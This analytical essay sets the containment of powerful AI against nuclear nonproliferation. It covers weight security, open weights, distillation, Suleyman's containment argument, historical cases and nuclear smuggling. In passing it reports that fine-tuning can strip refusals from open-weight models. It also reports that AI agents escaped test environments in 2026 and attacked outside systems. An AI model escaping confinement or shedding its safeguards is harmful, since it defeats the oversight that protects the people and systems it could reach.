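# Containment of powerful AI and the risk of leakage to rogue actors

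## Background on nuclear material and AI models

In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), containment means limiting who can obtain and use the most capable systems, and being able to take them back. Leakage occurs when such a capability reaches people its holders did not intend to have it. People who worry about leakage usually argue that a sufficiently dangerous technology has to be contained, that people outside any government's control can use it to destabilise states if they obtain it, and that governments that fear this will extend their powers of control and policing. Much of the argument's vocabulary, and most of its precedents, come from nuclear weapons.

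### Who makes the comparison

An article in the defence-policy magazine War on the Rocks mentions more than fifty analogies for AI, from electricity to contact with extraterrestrials, and says that the nuclear one has won out. Some heads of AI companies use the nuclear analogy.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made his best-known comparison of AI to nuclear material in a June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He considers cars, aircraft and drugs the best analogy for AI at present, and proposes a regulator modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. But he writes that a time may come, "perhaps relatively soon", when the most powerful systems look "more like weaponizable nuclear materials" and threaten humanity as well as public safety. Stricter rules might then be necessary. Later in the essay, discussing rivalry between states,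 he says without any such condition that AI resets strategy "like nuclear weapons, but potentially even more so". The Irish Times (2026) had reported in January that he likened selling advanced AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT maker OpenAI, uses nuclear inspection as a model for overseeing AI without likening AI to a nuclear weapon. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human level. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks civilian nuclear programmes. Under their proposal, any project above a set threshold of capability or computing power would have to accept inspections, audits, safety tests and limits on deployment, while projects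 well below it would be exempt. Altman was slightly more tentative in New Delhi in February 2026, when he said he expected the world "may need" such a body (Independent on Saturday, 2026). In the same speech, NDTV reported, he warned that centralising AI in one company or country "could lead to ruin".

Altman has since returned to the idea in private. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, published in October 2026, reported that he had told his staff about the proposals the industry has discussed for developing AI safely. According to Long Yue's Chinese-language summary for Wallstreetcn, he preferred an IAEA-style body to a merger of the leading labs, and called a monopoly obviously bad.

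In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, John Ratcliffe (2026), director of the US Central Intelligence Agency, recalled talking with the president's advisers about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. He said that one could fairly describe their capabilities as "akin to digital nuclear weapons". He did not argue for the comparison, and most of the speech was about procurement and the reorganisation of his agency. The news agency AFP interpreted the remark as a tacit defence of Washington's recent restrictions on the release of powerful models in *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*, published by The Straits Times.

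### Fissile material

A nuclear bomb gets its energy from fission. A neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. The reaction grows only if each fission causes, on average, more than one other. Very few materials allow this in a bomb, and the two that matter in practice are plutonium and uranium rich in uranium-235. In arms control, "fissile materials" refers to these two. Nobody can build a nuclear bomb without fissile material, even with a design, explosives and electronics.

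Neither material occurs naturally in usable form. Mined uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain the explosive reaction. The two isotopes are chemically almost identical, so a plant has to separate them by mass, which differs by little more than 1%. Plants usually do this with gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that each slightly raise the share of uranium-235 in a uranium gas before passing the gas to the next machine. Fuel for most power reactors contains 3 to 5% uranium-235. The IAEA classes uranium as highly enriched at 20% or above, and weapons designers prefer about 90%.

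A simple balance shows the scale. If *x* stands for the share of uranium-235 in the product, the feed and the waste, then the feed needed for each kilogram of product is

(*x*(product) − *x*(waste)) / (*x*(feed) − *x*(waste)).

Making one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90% uranium-235 takes about 218 kilograms of natural uranium, assuming the natural uranium contains 0.711% uranium-235 and the waste contains 0.3%. Making 28 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium therefore requires about six tonnes of natural uranium, and several thousand early-model centrifuges running for about a year.

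Plutonium requires a different plant of similar scale. It forms inside a nuclear reactor when uranium-238 captures neutrons. The operator must then dissolve the intensely radioactive fuel and extract the plutonium chemically, behind heavy shielding. During the Second World War, the United States employed tens of thousands of people at an enrichment complex it built at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and a plutonium complex it built at Hanford in Washington State. In *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, compares nuclear weapons with AI. He says a bomb requires fissile material, industrial infrastructure and the resources of a state, and calls these barriers "enormous and visible".

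To decide how much missing material should cause alarm, the IAEA uses the "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235. Uranium containing that much uranium-235 weighs about 28 kg at 90% enrichment and 125 kg at 20%. The figures include an allowance for losses in manufacture. They are thresholds for accounting and inspection, not the minimum needed for a bomb. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and critics have long argued that the agency should lower its numbers.

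### The treaty and the inspectors

Nonproliferation policy aims to stop a capability from spreading to new holders. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. They promise not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology.

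Safeguards are used to check the second promise. A member without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material to the IAEA, a Vienna-based agency that, according to Quartz, works with more than 170 member countries. Inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. They weigh and sample material, seal containers, install cameras and look for traces of undeclared work. They aim to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of material soon enough for other governments to react.

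States sign the treaty, submit the declarations and receive the inspectors, who mainly check whether a government has turned civilian material to military use. Each government remains responsible for guarding the stores on its territory against thieves. A terrorist group has no treaty obligations and no declared stocks to inspect.

### How an AI model is made and used

The models in question are neural networks: very large calculations, mostly multiplications and additions, whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers. These numbers are the model's weights. At the start of training they are random. A program feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network produces a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The program then measures the error, which is large if the network gave a low probability to the token that did come next. For each weight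 *w* it calculates how the error *L* would respond to a small change, and adjusts the weight accordingly:

*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*,

where *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. Many repetitions, over trillions of tokens, leave the network with weights that predict text well, and to do that it needs a good deal of what the text is about. Developers follow this with further training on worked examples, on ratings of its answers and on problems with checkable solutions. At this stage they also train the model to refuse dangerous requests.

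A common rule of thumb is that a model's main training run takes 6*ND* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens. Meta published both figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model that newer ones have since overtaken. Its 405 billion weights and roughly 15.6 trillion training tokens give about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. No ordinary computer could finish this in a human lifetime. Meta used up to 16,000 Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs), specialised chips that each perform thousands of multiplications at once. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips for this work, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them.

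Several proposals for control therefore begin with chips. Altman and his co-authors thought that tracking computing power and energy use "could go a long way" towards making an international agency workable. Amodei wants democracies to share chips and chip-making equipment with one another and deny them to adversaries.

Training produces a file of weights. At two bytes per weight, the file for Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model, and a compressed version runs on a single server with eight GPUs. The model takes a text and calculates the probabilities for the next token, then the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Generating each token takes about two operations per weight, so the training run took as much arithmetic as generating about 47 trillion tokens.

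Most frontier AI companies keep a model's weights on machines they control and sell access through a website or an interface for other software. Users get answers from the model but never receive the weights. The company can record what users ask, block some requests, close accounts and switch the model off. These controls depend on the weights staying secure, and Amodei wants the law to require companies to protect the weights and test their defences.

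With an open-weight model, by contrast, the developer publishes the file and anyone may download it. Meta did this with Llama, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba have done it with many of theirs. A user can then run the model on their own or rented chips, out of the developer's sight. They can also train it further, and a fairly small amount of training can remove the habit of refusing. (Open-weight is a narrower term than open-source, which in strict usage also requires the training code and information about the data.)

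Distillation can also copy part of a model's ability, without access to its weights. It means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean named the technique in 2015 and used it to compress a large network into a small one. Their student learns to match all of the teacher's probabilities by minimising −Σ *p*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the probability the teacher gives to option *i* and *q*ᵢ is the student's. These probabilities contain more information than the top answer alone. For example, if the teacher labels a photograph "wolf" but gives "husky" nearly as high a probability and "teapot" almost none, the student also learns that wolves look more like huskies than teapots.

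A service usually returns only text, but a student model can learn from text as well. In March 2023 a group at Stanford University had an OpenAI model write 52,000 instructions with answers, trained a small Meta model on them, and produced a passable chatbot, Alpaca, for less than $600. Later that year, researchers at Berkeley found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT picked up its style far better than its accuracy. In 2025 DeepSeek got stronger results by training smaller models on about 800,000 samples from its pipeline for R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. One with 32 billion weights solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition, compared with 47% when DeepSeek trained the same base model by trial and error instead. But DeepSeek was copying its own model, with full access that an outsider would not have.

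### Companies, states and non-state actors

Private companies own most frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI lead in the United States. The leading Chinese developers are also companies, though their government directs them more closely. Daalder contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which no private company may build, own or sell. In the United States, only the president can order their use. The head of a company has usually decided whether to release an AI model, according to the article in War on the Rocks.

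In security policy, "non-state actor" normally refers to criminal gangs and terrorist groups, though a person working alone also qualifies. United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004), on weapons of mass destruction, defines the term as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State". A licensed company that obeys its country's laws is not a non-state actor in this sense, although an employee who stole its model weights might be.

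"Rogue actor" is a looser term with no settled legal meaning. It covers anyone willing to use a dangerous capability outside accepted rules. Fears of leakage centre on non-state actors, but governments can be rogue actors too, and American officials have called North Korea, among others, a "rogue state". Writers on AI also use "rogue" for the software itself, as Daalder does when he describes models that broke out of their test environments in 2026 and attacked other companies' systems. The developers still had those models, and nobody had stolen them or passed them on.

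## What it means to contain a technology

The word "containment" entered the AI debate largely through Mustafa Suleyman, a British entrepreneur who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and later became chief executive of Microsoft AI. *The Coming Wave* (2023), his bestseller with Bhaskar about AI and synthetic biology (the engineering of living organisms), defines containment as the ability to "monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". *From the Page* (2025), an extract from the book, extends this ability to every stage of development and deployment, and adds that containment sometimes means stopping a technology from spreading at all.

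### The parts of the definition

This definition covers three abilities. Preventing spread means few people ever obtain the technology. Limiting use means many people have it, but law or design stops them from doing certain things with it. Withdrawal means taking it back after it has spread. A government can have one of these abilities and lack the other two.

In Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), an interview, Suleyman cited today's "unbelievably safe" aircraft as a technology that people have successfully contained, and credited "an extremely strict licensing regime". Regulators limit the use of aircraft by controlling who may build, fly and maintain them, but nobody stopped aircraft from spreading, and no government could now recall them. Nuclear weapons are nearly the opposite case, because few states have them but no outside authority can dictate what those states do with them.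 Suleyman (2024), in *Containment for AI*, calls them "at best a very partial and uneasy exception" to the rule that technologies spread.

The developer of an AI model keeps all three abilities as long as it alone has the weights. If the developer or a thief publishes them, the developer can no longer prevent their spread. Legal limits on use will then restrain only people who obey the law or fear the police, and withdrawing the model is nearly impossible, because copies cost almost nothing and never wear out.

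Suleyman himself uses "containment" more broadly, to include regulation, technical safety, new forms of company ownership and new kinds of accountability. In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (2023), he warns against picturing a "magic box" that can seal a technology away, except perhaps for rogue malware or pathogens, and prefers the image of guardrails. Under so broad a definition, almost any sensible policy towards a technology counts as containing it, and it is hard to say what would count as failure. Three narrower questions can be answered: who can obtain a capability, who can use it and whether anyone can take it back.

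### Why AI is hard to contain

Suleyman and Bhaskar name four features of the new technologies that make containment harder: asymmetry, hyper-evolution, omni-use and autonomy.

Asymmetry means that a small group can do damage far out of proportion to its resources. SuperSummary's study guide describes the book's example from Ukraine in 2022, where software engineers, drone hobbyists and soldiers fitted drones with small explosives, destroyed vehicles and a supply base, and helped force a Russian column back. Controls that cover governments and large companies may be enough for fighter jets, but they would miss a dozen hobbyists, so containing an asymmetric technology means accounting for many more people.

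Hyper-evolution is development too fast for institutions to keep up with. Suleyman connects it with the move from "atoms toward bits", because things made of information improve and get cheaper faster than things made of metal. He points out that the price of transistors has collapsed, unlike that of fighter jets. Rules written for one generation of models may therefore not cover the next. Rapid development helps those trying to contain the technology in one way, because a stolen model soon falls behind the best ones, but the model keeps any dangerous abilities it had when it was stolen.

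A technology is omni-use if it serves a very large number of purposes, as a computer does, rather than one, as a nuclear weapon does. The online notes *Four features of the coming wave that make containment challenging* give the example of a drug-discovery program, which can look for poisons as well as cures. Omni-use is probably the most serious obstacle to preventing a technology's spread, because hospitals, banks and schools all want the technology for good reasons, and a restriction strict enough to stop a criminal would also keep it from them.

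Autonomy is the capacity to operate without human direction. Most controls on technology, such as licences, inspections and prosecutions, work by controlling people. If a system can choose its own next step, controlling its operators no longer guarantees control of what it does.

To judge whether a technology is containable, Suleyman considers the four features and also asks whether safe alternatives exist, whether the technology gives a country a strategic advantage, whether it favours attack or defence, and whether scarce materials or skills hold it back. AI does badly on most of these. The main exception is scarcity, since advanced chips depend on a few suppliers with specialised machines and knowledge, and Suleyman thinks this helps containment "in the near term". He told Axios that humans would still be able to control AI because it runs on physical chips and cables.

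### The ten steps

The book proposes ten steps, starting with engineers and widening to society as a whole. Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs go through them in *AI's Wave* (2024), a critical review in Issues in Science and Technology. Suleyman wants an "Apollo program" for research on AI safety and biosafety, and audits to verify that safety measures work. He would slow development by using choke points in the supply chain, for example through export controls on chips. He also wants critics of the technology to help build it, and companies to combine profit with a public purpose.

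Under the remaining steps, states should build technology themselves, set standards, license the most capable systems and agree on an equivalent of the nuclear treaty. Researchers need a culture of admitting failures openly, and popular movements should press for all of this. The tenth step, coherence, is to make the other nine support one another.

Of these measures, only the choke points, the licences and the treaty limit who can obtain a dangerous capability. Most of the others would make AI safer or its makers more accountable, which is worthwhile but does little to contain a copy that has already escaped.

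### Containment and its neighbours

Containment also has a Cold War meaning. In February 1946 George Kennan, an American diplomat in Moscow, sent Washington a long telegram that described the Soviet Union as inherently expansionist and urged resistance to its influence. *The Coming Wave by Mustafa Suleyman review* (Shapiro, 2023) begins with this telegram. Kennan made the case publicly in *Foreign Affairs* in 1947. Rein summarises it in *The New Containment* as the view that the West had to confront Soviet expansion anywhere. The strategy strengthened Europe's flanks but also drew the United States into counterproductive engagements elsewhere.

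Kennan wanted to contain a government, whose leaders could calculate, bargain and tire. A technology has no leaders, so the pressure has to fall on the people who make and use it. Suleyman acknowledges his debt to Kennan, whose strategy also combined many kinds of pressure, but says that he wants a balance of power "between humans and their tools". The two kinds of containment can overlap, as in American controls on chip exports to China, which restrict a technology and hold back a rival. Suleyman suggested to Axios that governments could apply the same thinking at home, to limit who develops the most powerful AI.

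Containment is easy to confuse with several other policies, and an example can show how they differ. Suppose a company has a model that finds unknown flaws in banking software, and a criminal gang wants to use it.

**Nonproliferation** is the part of containment that deals with spread. It would keep the gang and other new holders from getting the model, but leave existing holders free to use it. According to a paraphrase of the book, with quotations, in P2P Foundation's *Technological Containtment*, Suleyman concedes that some anti-proliferation is necessary and that it means "real censorship, possibly well beyond national borders".

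**Deterrence** is the use of threats to discourage a gang that may get the model from attacking with it. The threatened punishment must outweigh anything the attack could gain. The threat works only if the victim can identify and reach the attacker, and if the attacker has something to lose. States with nuclear weapons deter one another because each has cities to lose and the others know where they are.

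**Alignment** concerns the model's own aims, and whether it does what its developers or users intend. A well-aligned model might refuse to help rob a bank, but a gang that has the weights can train the refusal away. A model that follows its user's wishes would also help a thief who became its user. Conversely, a badly aligned model could sit on a well-guarded server and never leak.

**Resilience** is the bank's responsibility. If the bank repairs its software, keeps backups and can restore its accounts within hours, the attack does little harm. The bank can do this without knowing who the attackers are, which makes resilience attractive where containment is weak.

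**Confinement** keeps a running system inside a closed test environment while the company examines it, so that it cannot reach the bank. The incidents of 2026, in which laboratories' own agents reached outside systems, were failures of confinement and involved no leakage. But a gang that downloads a model may confine it on its own machines and still use it for crime.

### Four historical cases

*Firearms in Tokugawa Japan.* Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to the island of Tanegashima in 1543. Japanese smiths quickly learned to copy them, and within a few decades warlords were using them in large numbers. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, ended the civil wars and brought gunmaking under official supervision. Noel Perrin's book *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) made Japan the standard example of a country that renounced an advanced weapon.

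Later historians have qualified that story. David Howell has shown that villagers kept many guns under the Tokugawa, to hunt and to drive deer and boar off their crops. The shogunate limited the military use of guns but never withdrew them, and with little demand from armies the technology hardly advanced. This lasted for about two and a half centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853 and Japan's rulers rushed to rearm. Japan had been unusually well placed to limit guns because it was an island country with tight limits on foreign trade and no serious foreign enemy. The P2P Foundation paraphrase rightly lists Tokugawa resistance to outside technology among attempts that failed "in the long run", though few policies of any kind last as long.

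In the 1440s Europe had one printing press of Johannes Gutenberg's kind, in Mainz. Fifty years later it had about 1,000, according to Mustafa Suleyman's *The Coming Wave*. Countries such as France and Italy each went from producing a few hundred thousand manuscripts a century to printing around 400,000 books a year. The Ottoman Empire is the usual counterexample. Brad Worley, reviewing the book for the US Air Force's university press, mentions the empire's thwarted attempt to restrict printing in Arabic, but historians disagree about whether the sultans ever issued the bans that tradition attributes to them. Jewish printers were working in Istanbul from the 1490s, but a Muslim-run press printing in Arabic script opened there only in the 1720s. Whatever the reason, the delay of more than two centuries applied to one script and one community.

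European authorities could not prevent the printing press from spreading, but they had more success controlling what printers published. England licensed books and restricted the number of master printers until Parliament let the law lapse in 1695. The Catholic Church maintained its Index of Prohibited Books from 1559 to 1966. Forbidden books still circulated, often from presses across a border, so these controls limited only some uses of the press in some places.

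*Ozone-destroying chemicals.* Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 chemists warned that they could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and every country eventually joined. Industrial countries ended nearly all production of CFCs by 1996, and developing countries did so by 2010 with money from a common fund.

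This is the clearest case of withdrawal, and it has held for decades. It was possible because a few large companies made most of the chemicals, the treaty restricted trade with countries outside it, and, as Suleyman notes, cheaper and safer alternatives existed. Cheating still occurred. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. Air sampling could detect the cheating because the gas shows up in the atmosphere wherever someone releases it, but a copied AI model gives off no such trace.

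The treaty mainly stopped production, and governments could wait for old refrigerators to wear out. Stopping production of new AI models would prevent more capable ones from appearing, but the files already in circulation would keep working as well as before.

*Human reproductive cloning.* In 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell. Many countries banned using the technique to produce a child, but the United States has no federal ban, and in 2005 the United Nations could agree only on a non-binding declaration. Nearly three decades after Dolly, nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned human baby.

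National laws and the disapproval of other scientists limited human cloning, but knowledge of the technique spread freely. Laboratories clone cattle and pets, and in 2018 a Chinese team announced cloned monkeys. It is hard to say how much credit the bans deserve, because cloning fails often, requires many eggs and surrogate mothers, and offers would-be parents little that they cannot get by other means. Restraint failed in gene editing, where the temptation was stronger. Scientists had a similar understanding that nobody should edit the genes of a future child, but in 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced that he had done it. The children had already been born when a Chinese court sent him to prison.

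None of the four cases looks much like AI. Where authorities contained a technology for long, it had few producers, a substitute, weak demand or a single ruler controlling it. AI has few producers as long as the chips stay scarce and the weights stay secret, but it largely lacks the other conditions.

### Whether containment is possible

The first chapter of *The Coming Wave* is titled "Containment Is Not Possible" and the thirteenth is titled "Containment Must Be Possible". Read literally, the titles contradict each other, but Suleyman and Bhaskar soften them slightly by saying that containment is not possible "on the face of it" and must be possible "for all our sakes". The "must" expresses a need, which is not evidence that containment can be achieved. If it were impossible, the money and effort should go into resilience.

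The case for "not possible" is stronger, but it also has a weakness. It relies on the historical pattern that almost every foundational technology, from the plough to the aeroplane, became cheaper and easier to use, and spread. Worley reports that the book counts 24 earlier general-purpose technologies. But a technology becomes general-purpose or foundational by spreading, so the list excludes any that a society stopped early and cannot show how often stopping works. This selection effect gives only modest reason for optimism about containing AI, which is already in general use. It matters more for particular dangerous capabilities that few people have yet.

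The two claims could both be true if nobody can prevent AI from spreading but governments can and must limit its uses. Suleyman sometimes seems to mean this. In his 2024 essay he writes that containment aims to keep the technology safe and controlled, not to stop it. Yet a few paragraphs after calling AI's spread inevitable, he writes that it must be contained "both in its proliferation and in its negative impacts". In 80,000 Hours' *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, he also warned that publishing future generations of models would put "massively chaotic destabilising tools in the hands of absolutely everybody". Someone had compared preventing this to stopping the rain by catching it in your hands. Suleyman called the comparison a very good rebuttal, but still thought that people had to discuss the issue.

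Reviewers have criticised the remedies more than the diagnosis. Mitcham and Fuchs find "something deeply naive and unrealistic" about many of them. Their best argument concerns the Apollo programme for safety, and draws on the economist Richard Nelson's distinction between putting a man on the moon and lifting people out of poverty. The moon landing was a hard engineering task with an agreed goal, whereas an international safety programme would involve governments and companies that disagree about the goal. Mitcham and Fuchs also ask which nation or international body could detect and prevent uncontained AI development. Worley calls most, if not all, of the steps "grandiose and largely unattainable" because of their cost and the bureaucracy they would require. Diplomatic Courier's *Keeping AIs in Their Box* is more favourable and calls the steps "generally sensible", though there may still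 be nobody willing to take them.

In their review of *The Coming Wave* for Joint Force Quarterly, Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025) object that Suleyman relies too heavily on the nation-state. If almost anyone can eventually use American or Chinese advances, no state can contain them alone, and states would have to give up some sovereignty to cooperate. This seems right about preventing spread, and it makes containment even harder. Suleyman himself writes that every nation wants both to be at the technological frontier and to regulate it, so that "advantage and control point in opposing directions". Companies face the same conflict. In 2023, while calling for licences, Suleyman was running Inflection AI, and he told Axios that his firm would welcome government in when its models were a hundred times larger than the frontier models of the day.

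The best reply to all this is that containment is a matter of degree. Mitcham and Fuchs quote Suleyman's own version, which is that governments can slow some technologies for a while and that "buying time in an era of hyperevolution is invaluable". On this view, export controls that delay a capability by a year have achieved something, even if everyone has it the year after.

How much they have achieved depends on what defenders do with the year. Lead time is the interval between a capability's first appearance in a restricted model and its general availability. Call it *t*, and let *d* be the time that defenders need, counting from the same day, to protect themselves. They are then exposed for a period of

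max(0, *d* − *t*).

If banks need nine months to repair the flaws that a new model can find, and criminals obtain an equally good model after six, the banks are exposed for three months. Three more months of containment would remove that exposure, and any further delay would add no protection against this threat. This is true only if a defence exists and the defenders start work at once, which requires the company to warn them or let them use the model early. Software makers can often repair a flaw within weeks once they know about it. The equivalent defence against a new pathogen is a vaccine, which has to be developed, tested, manufactured and given to millions of people, and in the worst case nobody finds one. Delay would then only postpone the harm, and containment would have to last indefinitely. Suleyman's critics have good reason to doubt that this kind of containment is possible.

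## How far nuclear material was kept from non-state actors

Governments have had to contain fissile material indefinitely, because plutonium-239, the main isotope in weapons plutonium, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, and no later defence can undo a nuclear explosion in a city. More than eighty years after the first bombs, there is no evidence that a non-state group has ever exploded a nuclear bomb, though how close any group has come is harder to establish.

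IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from an independent panel of arms-control experts, estimates that the world had about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025. If all the uranium were weapons-grade, the two stocks together would amount to more than 100,000 of the IAEA's "significant quantities", each roughly enough for one bomb. An error of 0.01% in an inventory of the uranium could leave enough for four bombs unaccounted for.

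### The trafficking record

The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database collects governments' reports of nuclear and other radioactive material outside regulatory control. It lists 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Most had nothing to do with bombs, such as lost industrial sources and contaminated scrap metal, and only 14% involved nuclear material of any kind. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the agency found a confirmed or likely link to trafficking or malicious use in 359 incidents and probably no link in 3,147, while the intent behind the other 1,120 is unclear.

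Cases involving weapons-usable material are much rarer. The IAEA's (2019) fact sheet for 1993 to 2018 lists 12 trafficking incidents involving highly enriched uranium and two involving plutonium. It also lists three uranium incidents and one plutonium incident of unclear intent, and 18 uranium incidents and one plutonium incident unconnected with trafficking. Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019* gives the same trafficking figures a year later. An older IAEA count had 16 trafficking cases by 2005, but the agency has since changed its categories. Most seizures of weapons-usable material involved grams. Physics Today reports that a few involved kilograms, most recently in 1994.

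These are records of smuggling that failed. Reporting is voluntary, and the 236 reports received in 2025 came from only 34 of the 145 participating states. The IAEA does not know how many sales succeeded. It also found signs that some of the seized material was a sample from a larger stock, so a seizure of a few grams may mean someone had more to sell.

### After the Soviet collapse

The Soviet Union left behind tens of thousands of nuclear warheads and hundreds of tonnes of fissile material when it broke up in 1991. Their security had depended more on closed borders and strict surveillance of staff than on good locks and accurate inventories. The surveillance then weakened, and many nuclear workers went months without pay.

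Between May and October 1992, a chemical engineer at the Luch institute near Moscow stole 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium, a little at a time. He had no buyer. Police found the uranium only because they suspected him of stealing equipment, according to Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents*. In November 1993, a naval officer entered a shipyard near Murmansk through a hole in the fence, sawed off a padlock and took about 4.5 kg of uranium enriched to roughly 20%. The military prosecutor concluded that "potatoes were guarded better," as quoted in Bunn's *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (2006).

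Two seizures in 1994 alarmed Western governments most. In August, German police at Munich airport stopped a suitcase from Moscow containing about 360 grams of plutonium. German intelligence had used undercover buyers, and critics said the operation had created the demand it exposed. In December, police in Prague found 2.7 kg of uranium enriched to nearly 88% in a parked car. The Prague uranium was about a tenth of a significant quantity, and the Munich plutonium about a twentieth. Later seizures were smaller, such as about 170 grams of highly enriched uranium in Georgia in 2003 and 4.4 grams in Moldova in 2011.

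Bunn, a Harvard researcher and former White House adviser, found no known case of stolen weapons-usable material that seemed to involve a real buyer or come close to a sale. He adds that competent thieves with buyers may go undetected. But finding a partner is a serious obstacle even for real thieves and buyers, since each side has to worry that the other is a swindler, a killer or a policeman.

### The break-in at Pelindaba

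The most worrying known attack on a nuclear site happened in South Africa, which had built six bombs under apartheid, dismantled them and kept the uranium. Shortly after midnight on 8 November 2007, four armed men cut through the fence of the Pelindaba research centre, near Pretoria, where a vault held about 220 kg of weapons-usable uranium. The Center for Public Integrity's *The assault on Pelindaba* reports that the men slipped past high-voltage wires, disabled alarms, cut a communications cable and shut off power to part of the fence. They then walked about three-quarters of a mile to the emergency control centre and climbed in using a ladder from a fire truck. A second group broke through the fence elsewhere.

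The supervisor scheduled for that night, who used a wheelchair, had swapped shifts with a colleague. The colleague brought her dog and her fiancé, an off-duty firefighter. The dog's barking alerted him, and he fought the intruders while she called for help. They shot him in the chest and fled with a mobile phone. The security force never confronted either group.

It is still unclear what the intruders wanted. South African ministers called the break-in a burglary, but an unpublished investigation for the company that runs the site concluded that trained men with inside help had probably come for the uranium. Bunn told the Center that nobody breaches a 10,000-volt fence to steal a phone. The Institute for Security Studies' *Why is Pretoria so jealously guarding its fissile material?* notes that some officials doubt the uranium was the target. A leaked intelligence document covered in Al Jazeera's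 *Spy Cables* attributed the break-in to Chinese espionage. The arrests are also disputed. *A Nuclear Site Is Breached*, an opinion article reprinted by Almendron, reports that police arrested three suspects within days, but the Center found that prosecutors never charged anyone.

IAEA experts who visited Pelindaba after the raid found "no evidence" of a threat to the sensitive nuclear areas, according to UN News' *No evidence of risk at trespassed South Africa nuclear plant* (2008). The raiders did not reach the vault, and nobody has shown that they could have opened it. The raid is good evidence that perimeter security was poor, but much weaker evidence that terrorists nearly got a bomb.

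### The Khan network

The largest known leak of nuclear technology began with Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who joined an Amsterdam engineering firm in 1972. The firm did research for Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company. In late 1974, a few months after India's first nuclear test, the firm lent Khan to Urenco's plant at Almelo for 16 days to translate German documents about advanced centrifuges. He had already written to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his help. A colleague, Frits Veerman, saw centrifuge drawings in Khan's home and warned his superiors. Khan left for Pakistan in December 1975 and did not return.

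A. Q. Khan took copies of centrifuge designs and a list of the companies that supplied the parts. He took no fissile material, so Pakistan had to make its own. The government gave him a laboratory at Kahuta, near Islamabad, and his buyers ordered components from European firms, many of which sold them legally. Pakistan could enrich uranium to weapons grade by the mid-1980s and tested its first bombs in 1998. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence of attempted espionage in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because prosecutors had not served the summons properly.

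Khan and his suppliers then began to sell centrifuge technology as well as buy it. In 1987 his associates met Iranian officials in Dubai and sold them centrifuge drawings and sample parts for a few million dollars. In a second deal in the mid-1990s, the network sold Iran parts for about 500 centrifuges and drawings of a better model. North Korea received around two dozen centrifuges, with drawings and advice, while Pakistan was buying North Korean missiles.

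Libya was the network's most ambitious customer. From 1997 it acquired 20 complete centrifuges and parts for 200 more, then ordered 10,000 of a better model. The network also supplied uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, and drawings of a Chinese bomb from the 1960s. Estimates of the total price reach about $100 million. The network had made Iraq an offer in 1990, but Iraqi officials suspected a trap.

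By then the network had a factory making parts in Malaysia, and engineers and workshops in Switzerland, Turkey and South Africa. Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman, organised orders in Dubai. Britain and the United States had been watching the network for years and had recruited informants, including a Swiss engineer at the Malaysian factory. The two governments waited to learn more, and deliveries continued in the meantime. In October 2003 they had a German ship, the BBC China, diverted to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya.

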